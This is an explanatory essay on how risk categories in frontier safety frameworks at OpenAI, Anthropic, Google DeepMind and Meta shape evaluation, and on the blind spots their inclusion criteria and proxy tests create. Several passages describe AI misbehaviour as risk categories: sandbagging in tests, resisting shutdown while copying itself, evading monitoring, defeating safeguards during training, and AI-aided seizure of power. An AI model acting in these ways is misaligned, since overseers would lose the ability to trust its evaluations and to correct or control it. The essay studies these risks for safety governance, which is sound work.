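# How risk categories in frontier safety frameworks create blind spots in evaluation

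## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they divide risk

A frontier safety framework is a policy that states which severe risks an AI developer tests its most capable models for, and what the developer does when a test shows that a model has become dangerous. Most large developers now publish one. Each framework covers a short list of risk categories, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, and this list largely determines which dangers the company has to look for before it releases a model. The required tests can entirely miss a hazard that is outside the list or falls between two categories.

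A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write prose, program computers, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. Nobody can test everything such a model might do, so developers have to choose what to test.

### From an ability to a safeguard

The choice starts with a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to a specific harm, including who acts and how. In one threat scenario in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an attacker uses a model to break into a company's network, then steals its most valuable data or holds the company to ransom. The attack takes much less money or time than it would without advanced AI. Meta works out which abilities the attacker would need from the model, including planning and running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms.

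A capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability. Meta begins with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The score is the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If that chance is below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and requires no harder test. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back the planned release until it has tested the model on more realistic attacks.

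A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the developer's duties change. Meta, for example, can rate a model high-risk if it completes one break-in on a realistic corporate network without triggering an alert from the standard defences. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening prompts and answers, and restricting who gets access. Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers that result from training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the other protections. Meta releases a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

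The result is a rule of the form "if this ability, then this safeguard". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the ideal version as a pair of thresholds. When a measure of risk reaches its threshold, a measure of control must reach a matching one, and a developer that cannot meet the control threshold should pause development or release.

Companies apply the rule in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI has not yet specified which safeguards would suffice at the Critical level, and says it would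 halt further development until it has. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may also consider whether other companies' public models already offer the same ability with weaker protections.

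Frameworks differ in how firmly they commit to the "then" half of the rule. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

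On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving the company Hugging Face had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containing models during training.

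Anthropic's case concerned the automation of AI research. The relevant threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In November the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, basing the decision "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A few days earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

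People can reasonably dispute both decisions, but there were decisions to dispute only because the company had listed the ability in question and set a threshold for it.

### Where the frameworks came from

The first frameworks date from late 2023. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September of that year (Anthropic, 2026). METR published a primer on such policies around the same time, and OpenAI introduced its first Preparedness Framework by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

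At the AI Seoul Summit that month, leading developers promised to publish their own frameworks, and by late 2025 twelve had done so. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

Lawmakers have since built on these voluntary documents. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable models can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. Some developers address these legal requirements in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation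 of its approach. A risk missing from a company's main framework may therefore still appear in its legal documents.

### The categories in late 2026

OpenAI divides its list into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. It measures Tracked Categories at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for them. Research Categories are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the conditions for tracking, and OpenAI studies them without the same duty to test. Google DeepMind also has two tiers, with critical levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The table compares the main lists at four developers.

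| Developer and version | Weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological as a Research Category | Yes | Yes, as "AI self-improvement" | Research Categories only | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | No | Yes, within automated research in "key domains" | Yes, as misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | No |
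| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the lower tier, as stealth and situational awareness | Yes, as an "exploratory" level |
| Meta, version 2, 2026 | Chemical and biological | Yes, including large-scale scams | As part of loss of control | Yes, as loss of the ability to evaluate or monitor a model | No |

All four companies list biological and chemical weapons, but they differ on other risks. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons or for harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to large-scale harm. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, although in June Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law should require frontier developers to test for certain catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

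Loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is the least settled category. OpenAI splits it into several Research Categories, including "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test from how it would in real use, making the result misleading. Another is a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. Meta looks for the failure of two means of control, understanding a model before release and overseeing it afterwards, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow.

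Two frameworks can use the same label for different risks. Meta's cyber category includes large-scale fraud, extortion and scams, including schemes that build a victim's trust over a long period. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by attacks on protected computer systems and by finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that was very good at running scams but mediocre at hacking could therefore cross a threshold at Meta and none at OpenAI.

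Other developers' lists have a similar core. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the company's "tracked high-risk capabilities", and its 2025 framework also covered offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Amazon's 2025 framework named CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. In the same year, xAI grouped its risks under malicious use and loss of control. A minority of developers include more everyday harms. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models mainly to businesses, addressed child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination in its 2025 framework.

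### Blind spots and how they arise

Most developers work on harms such as discrimination, but outside their frameworks. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and handles many lesser harms through its other safety work. Anthropic handles lesser harms through its Usage Policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models, and through its research on effects on society. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) likewise places a broader set of risks under the company's general AI governance programme. Developers report many of the resulting tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models.

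So a company can test for a hazard that its framework leaves out, but it has not set in advance a result at which it must add safeguards or stop. If a model does badly on a test for biased answers, managers may delay the release, correct the fault or go ahead. Meta notes that its final decisions may take account of factors beyond the framework, so managers may hold a model back for such a reason but are not required to.

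A blind spot is a hazard that every required evaluation would miss because of where a framework draws the boundaries between risk categories. A researcher might still find it in an optional test, or a user might find it after release. Blind spots arise in four ways.

Companies make a risk a category only if it meets their inclusion criteria, and some hazards do not. Meta includes only outcomes whose harm is immediate or cannot be remedied. It acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", calls them serious, and assigns them to other processes. OpenAI has five similar criteria and argues that a high bar gives the gravest risks the attention they deserve. The companies leave these hazards out deliberately, and whether that is a mistake depends on how well the other processes work.

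A company can also include a hazard in a risk category but leave it out of the test for that category. Anthropic's category for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and finds their abilities easier to assess. A model that could greatly speed up weapons development would belong to the category, but the test would detect it only if it also excelled at AI research.

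Other hazards depend on several capabilities at once. For example, a model that is good at impersonating people but only moderately skilled at hacking might talk an employee into giving up a password and then do damage inside the network, though neither ability would have been enough alone. Tests that measure each ability separately could put the model below every threshold. Threat scenarios that follow an attack from beginning to end reduce this problem, but only if someone has thought of the right scenario.

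Frameworks can also miss a hazard because nobody has thought of it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries, and found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The study measures only written commitments, so a company with a low score may still be looking for such risks. Meta describes workshops in which experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind commits to keep assessing whether other domains could give rise to severe risks. Neither commitment includes a threshold, because a company cannot set one for a danger it has not identified.

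## The tests a hazard must pass to be listed

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but it has no matching duty to test whether people become emotionally dependent on the model. The difference comes from the company's inclusion criteria, which a hazard must meet to become a Tracked Category.

In February, Meta (2025) set out four criteria for listing a hazard. OpenAI published five in April 2025 and credits Meta's framework as a partial source. In June, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, described four similar features in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

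| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Meta, February 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The same, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate | "Credibility": a credible path to extreme harm, even an unlikely one |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion | No equivalent |
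| Severe | At least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm | "Catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | "Severity and scale": severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker | The same, compared with "existing tools and resources" | "Heightened marginal risk": the model adds danger beyond tools such as search engines |
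| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | The same | "Velocity and irreversibility": sudden or potentially irreversible effects, usually with little warning |

Meta states outright that a hazard must meet every criterion, and The Decoder reads OpenAI's list the same way. The Forum is less strict, describing frameworks as "especially valuable" for risks that share the features it lists. Requiring all five criteria keeps a list short even if each one is easy to meet. If a hazard had an 80% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of meeting all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

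A single scenario must also pass all five tests. OpenAI tracks a whole area of ability once it finds one qualifying risk there, so cybersecurity is listed because of attacks that could cripple critical systems, not because of everyday data theft. An area has no qualifying scenario if none of its harms is both large and quick, however much harm it contains in total.

### What each criterion screens out

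The plausibility criterion excludes dangers if nobody can yet explain how a model would lead to someone being harmed, but it allows unlikely ones. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a large enough potential harm justifies including low-probability scenarios, though it warns developers against becoming too speculative.

Meta and OpenAI have relaxed this criterion for dangers that worry them enough, listing them without specifying the final steps that would lead to harm. Meta now lists loss of control while conceding that many of the resulting harms may be impossible to foresee. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow if AI systems stopped performing as intended. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that it calls "hard-to-predict".

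The "measurable" criterion excludes hazards that have no good test. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category partly because much of the relevant expertise is secret, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta also leaves these weapons out, but puts more weight on the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, which a model's advice does little to reduce.

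Whether a hazard counts as severe depends on the company's threshold. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That financial figure is about ten times the Forum's. The Forum also cites the UK's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would meet the British threshold but not OpenAI's. Meta gives no figure. The laws that OpenAI addresses in its Frontier Governance Framework set a much lower threshold.

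OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. The loss of free elections or independent courts does not count in itself, although it may lead to harms that do.

"Net new" excludes harms that people could already cause just as well without frontier AI. A slight increase in ordinary spam does not meet this test. An old kind of harm can still qualify if AI changes who can cause it, how widely, or how cheaply. For example, a well-known biological weapon counts if AI enables a novice to make it. Deciding how big the change must be takes judgment. Meta lists automated scams because AI could make them significantly cheaper or faster to run.

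The result also depends on the baseline. Read literally, Meta's phrase "existing tools and resources" could include AI models already on the market, so each new model might look like a small step beyond the last. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs while each comparison looks harmless. OpenAI reduces this problem by suggesting a baseline of 2021 tools, and the current version of Meta's framework compares a model with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

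The last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", excludes slow harms unless they are beyond repair. The Forum is concerned that a sudden disaster leaves developers no time to react. With a slow harm, they can in principle observe and correct it. But the criterion excludes a slow harm whenever a remedy is feasible, whether or not the company applies it. The company may not notice the harm, or may not want to lose the customers who like the product as it is.

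Some slow harms may also become irreversible. Meta describes a workplace that relies on AI for so long that its staff lose the skills to review or override the system's decisions. Meta considers this potentially catastrophic but has not listed it as an outcome because methods for evaluating it are too immature.

### Many small harms

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and causes one additional death per million users each month. That is 1,000 deaths a month, or 12,000 a year, which meets OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths for severe harm. But no single event is large, because the deaths occur one at a time in different places, and each family knows of only one death.

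OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets no time limit and does not require a single event, so on a literal reading these deaths meet the severity bar. The criterion on speed is harder to meet. The 12,000 deaths are spread over the year, and the company could prevent further deaths by changing the chatbot, so an assessor could call the harm both gradual and remediable. Another could reply that each death is immediate and permanent. The wording does not specify whether "the outcome" is one death or the year's total.

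Testing for such a harm before release would be very difficult. A month-long trial with 10,000 people would produce an average of 0.01 deaths. The company would need about three million people in the trial for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would then have to distinguish that death from deaths with other causes. If seven in every 1,000 users die each year from any cause, there would be seven million deaths a year among a billion users, and the chatbot would add less than 0.2% to that total.

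Financial harm can add up in the same way. If a billion users each lost $200 a year, the total would be $200 billion a year, though few of them would think of their own loss as a disaster.

### Six hazards against the five criteria

OpenAI briefly explains some of its decisions but does not publish a score for each criterion. The table applies OpenAI's wording of the criteria to six hazards. A question mark means a reasonable assessor could decide the other way.

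| Hazard | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked Category |
| Automated cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Tracked Category |
| Election manipulation | Yes | No? | No? | No? | Yes? | Outside the framework |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No? | No? | Yes? | No? | Outside the framework |
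| Radiological device | Yes | No? | No? | No? | Yes | Research Category |
| AI-aided seizure of power | Yes? | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Not listed |

Even the biological category involves some judgment. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. These tests score answers and tool use, so people can dispute how well the scores reflect a novice's chance of producing a weapon.

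Cyber ability is easier to observe than the harm it could cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is harder to say whether an attack using those flaws would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

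Election manipulation is a close case, even though it falls outside the framework. Propaganda is old, but a campaign that tailors messages to millions of individual voters might be new in scale and cost. A manipulated result takes effect on a fixed date and is hard to reverse. On the other hand, manipulation kills nobody directly, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, it concluded that the risks did not fit its criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that conclusion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

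Whether emotional dependence qualifies for listing depends largely on whether an assessor adds up small harms. Researchers can survey users over weeks or months, but this differs from testing a model before anyone has used it. Older products also encouraged unhealthy attachment, although none could hold a conversation as current chatbots can.

A radiological device scatters radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives. It might kill few people but still make a city centre unusable, at enormous cost. Someone who already has the material may not need much help from a model, which counts against the hazard on the "net new" test. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and prioritises them in its research.

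In an AI-aided seizure of power, a small group might use AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally requires. A coup that needed hardly any accomplices would be a new kind of coup, and there is no agreed way to test how much a model could contribute to one. Under the severity criterion, a coup that permanently ended democratic government might not count as severe if it didn't kill thousands of people.

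More than half of the thirty judgments in the table are disputable, so the outcome depends heavily on who makes them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat models for Tracked Categories. The company also draws on outside experts and government advice.

### The case for a short list

Every additional category takes skilled people's time at each covered release. For each one, OpenAI has to maintain a threat model, run the tests, report the results to the Safety Advisory Group and prepare safeguards in case the model crosses a threshold. Thorough biological testing may require specialists and laboratory studies, and few people can design such work well. If the company doubled its list without doubling its staff, each category would receive less attention. Meta made this argument in 2025, when it chose to concentrate on cyber, chemical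 and biological attacks rather than spread its efforts across many theoretical risks. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise reserves its most rigorous governance for the most critical threats.

A promise to halt is also more believable when the list is short. Suppose each category has one test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. With three categories, about 14% of harmless models would trigger at least one alarm, and with thirty, about 79% would. Managers who had to stop work over most harmless models would soon find ways to ignore the tests or weaken the promise. Fewer and better tests would give them more reason to take an alarm seriously.

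A halt sets a developer back even when the alarm is genuine. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face incident both contributed. The pause still shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow its work over a listed danger, but it is hard to imagine the same response to dozens of lesser ones.

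Rare disasters also draw less attention than common harms with a similar expected toll. A weapon risk with a 1% chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, close to that of the chatbot that causes 12,000, but in 99 years out of 100 it causes none. The chatbot produces grieving families, lawsuits and news reports every month, so a company that set its priorities by visible harm would spend nearly everything on the chatbot. A separate list reserves time and money for disasters that have not happened yet, including some for which learning from the first occurrence would be too late.

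The Forum adds that governments generally agree about extreme risks, and that international laws and norms already cover some of them. People in different countries disagree much more about what counts as harmful political speech or an unhealthy relationship with a machine. A developer can set a limit on help with nerve agents without first settling those disagreements.

These are good reasons to keep a short list of grounds for a halt, but weaker reasons to have no fixed response to lesser dangers. A company could set a lower threshold at which it must investigate, restrict a feature or publish its findings, and Google DeepMind's lower tier partly does this. A short list can also mislead readers about how much of the danger it covers. Ziosi and colleagues note that lists of risks can give a false impression of completeness when little data supports them.

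### Whether "measurable" is a criterion of danger

Four of OpenAI's criteria describe the hazard: whether it could happen, how bad it would be, whether AI adds to it and whether people could recover. "Measurable" depends on how well the hazard can be tested for, which does not affect how dangerous it is. If two hazards are equally deadly and only one has a good test, the full set of duties applies only to that one under OpenAI's criteria. A company that neglected research into new tests could therefore keep its list short without reducing the risk.

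One argument for requiring that a hazard be measurable is that an "if this ability, then this safeguard" rule needs a test for the ability. Without one, managers cannot tell when a model has crossed the threshold, so they might never apply the safeguards or might apply them to everything. On this view, the requirement picks out the hazards a threshold can handle, and a hazard that fails it may still be serious. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) supports this reading, since it describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

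Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability-based criteria work poorly for risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. The harm may depend on who uses the model, which tools it can use and what decisions people let it make, so better tests of the model alone would not capture all of these factors.

Dropping the word "measurable" would probably not be enough. Meta has no separate criterion for measurement, yet it keeps several outcomes off its main list because the evaluations are too immature. One is an attack by drone swarms under a model's control. Meta suggests that it might first test whether a model can fly a simulated drone from down the street into a house and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model fails even this simple simulation, Meta could rule out the larger danger for now. A crude test like this takes little work, so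 "not measurable" can sometimes mean that nobody has built one yet.

Companies can also treat a weak test for a listed hazard as a reason for more caution, whereas they treat the lack of a test for an unlisted hazard as a reason to leave it off the list. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Meta takes a similar approach to models that may be able to evade monitoring.

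OpenAI's Research Categories partly close this gap, because a hazard without a good test is still named and studied, and can later be added to the main list. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these categories, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changing the framework.

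OpenAI also outlines possible responses that do not require a finished test. If a model might be deliberately underperforming in evaluations, OpenAI could assume a conservative upper limit for the model's real ability. If a model reaches the High level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI could require evidence that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to undermine them.

But a Research Category has no threshold that forces a halt and no deadline for producing a usable test. The five current categories are also narrow. Four concern a model that acts on its own or undermines the checks on it, and the fifth covers nuclear and radiological weapons. AI-aided seizure of power is an obvious candidate because the criterion it most clearly fails in the table is the need for a test, but OpenAI has not included it. The Research Categories don't help with emotional dependence either, which also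 does not clearly meet the criteria on severity and speed.

OpenAI has begun to require some safeguards without first testing for the specific danger. Since the summer of 2026, it has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, even if nobody has shown that the model is likely to misbehave. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI says it needs to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework, and plans to revise the framework to include these safeguards.

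## What is lost between a listed risk and its evaluation

A developer still has to turn a listed hazard into something it can test. OpenAI names a category, describes how the harm could happen, sets thresholds, chooses tests and decides what the results mean. By the end, it examines much less than the category's name suggests. OpenAI describes each of these stages for its biological and chemical category in the Preparedness Framework.

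### From a name to a decision

OpenAI's biological and chemical risk category covers a model's ability to speed up research in those fields and open it to more people, but the threat model narrows this to weapons. At the High level, OpenAI is concerned that terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents will become more likely and more frequent. That concern leaves out laboratory accidents and government weapons programmes. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework counts accidents as part of CBRN risk, but none of its tiers describes an accident.

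A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice, someone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. The second Critical criterion does not mention chemical weapons.

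OpenAI cannot ask a novice to build a weapon, so it tests proxy abilities that are safer to measure and should rise with the danger. It runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It prioritizes biological tests and uses their results for the chemical half of the category too.

OpenAI staff send the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. If no automated test reaches its warning score, the group may recommend no further action, so OpenAI could clear a model on chemical weapons without anyone testing its chemistry skills.

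### Chemical weapons

OpenAI puts biology first because biological attacks could be more severe than chemical ones, and it uses biological tests for both risks. This is reasonable if models that improve at biology usually improve at chemistry too, but the framework gives no figures on how closely the two abilities are correlated. A high biology score leads to safeguards against both kinds of weapon, but a model that was strong only in chemistry might not trigger any.

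Anthropic's tests have a similar gap. All the automated weapons tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concern biology. For chemistry, it relied on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Because the ratings are so few and so far apart, it is hard to tell whether the experts disagreed about the model or asked it for different things.

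Anthropic also runs an organic chemistry test, but reports it under the model's general scientific abilities, outside the weapons assessment. The gap matters more at Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, because Anthropic decided the model had not crossed it. Anthropic already treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons, and applies the safeguards for it.

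### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a Research Category. The Frontier Governance Framework includes them in a single chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category, but its two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, so no threshold covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI does test whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building such weapons. These tests measure a safeguard, but not how much the model could help someone who got around it. Kumar, Birur and colleagues took a similar approach in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), which measured how often ten models gave unsafe answers to questions about explosives and all four kinds of weapon.

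OpenAI plans to work with US national security officials on how best to assess nuclear and radiological risks. It doesn't specify in either of its frameworks what those officials test, or whether they have tested an OpenAI model. They may run classified tests that could still protect the public, but outsiders cannot check whether these cover radiological devices or what result would delay a release.

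OpenAI puts nuclear weapons and radiological devices in one category, but the case for leaving evaluation to governments is much weaker for radiological devices. The obstacles OpenAI cites, such as secret expertise and specialised equipment, apply to building a nuclear weapon. A radiological device takes less expertise, and researchers could study more of the problem in the open.

Other published tests do little to fill the gap. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear or radiological section. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used set of test questions, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of these documents describes a test of how much a model could help someone make a radiological device. Google DeepMind has the clearest reason to run one, because its threshold names all four kinds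 of weapon.

### Between the novice and the expert

OpenAI's two main thresholds cover a novice with a known agent and an expert with a new one. Neither covers an expert who wants to make a known agent more quickly, and a government laboratory working on a known agent would also fall outside both. The Frontier Governance Framework puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier, alongside models that offer little more than a search engine.

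Anthropic sets its thresholds slightly differently. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as recently updated, concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Many trained scientists fall between these two groups.

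Anthropic's own testing suggests that current models are useful to such people. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors. An attacker with a relevant doctorate might therefore get more from the model than a novice, although neither threshold describes that person.

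Safeguards for the lower threshold also hinder more skilled attackers, because the same filters screen everyone's requests. But Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards for researchers and organisations it has vetted, so it relies on vetting to keep out a trained attacker who applies for access.

Conventional explosives fall outside the category. The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bombing killed 168 people. That is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but above the 50 deaths in a single incident that its Frontier Governance Framework counts as a systemic risk. Yet none of the Frontier Governance Framework's four categories covers such a bomb. One reason to leave explosives out is that people could build large bombs long before AI, so a model may add little. But a developer would need to test how much a model helps to be confident of that.

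### How well the tests track the danger

Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a framework as a measuring instrument and applies two standards from social science, validity and reliability. A valid test measures the danger it is supposed to measure, and a reliable test gives consistent results.

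Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lets readers partly check both. For each automated test, the company set a threshold above which it considers the result notable.

| Test | Threshold it informs | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Known weapons | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Known weapons | 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.58 |
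| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Known weapons | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Novel weapons | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the benchmark |
| Predicting whether altered gene-therapy viruses assemble | Novel weapons | A specialised protein model used alone | Above the benchmark |

The three tests for known weapons support different conclusions. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test, which it distrusts because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. On the virology questions, recent models score more than twice the expert average, so a further rise is weak evidence that a model has just become dangerous.

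Updating software can also change how models rank. When Anthropic updated the virology questions to support newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

The model beat the benchmark in both automated tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. The company regards these tests as early indicators of one necessary skill. Anthropic gave more weight to human testers, who reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings.

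One of the human exercises used a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Five teams, each with a doctoral-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how they would have done without it.

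Anthropic reported a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was 8.4 days. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic does not say what score would have changed its decision. If the time saved keeps rising while feasibility stays low, it is unclear which result should count for more.

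A more direct method is to have novices attempt a safe simulation of an attack, some with the model and some without. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a threat simulation and considers such human studies stronger evidence than automated tests. However, these studies are slow and expensive. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 200 people in each group.

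### Deep dives and precaution

Developers reply that they do not rely on the proxies alone. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools and treats the result as a minimum, since users may later find ways to make the model perform better. Its Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a deep dive. Anthropic adds expert red-teaming, and in chemistry the red-teamers examined a hazard that the automated tests had left out.

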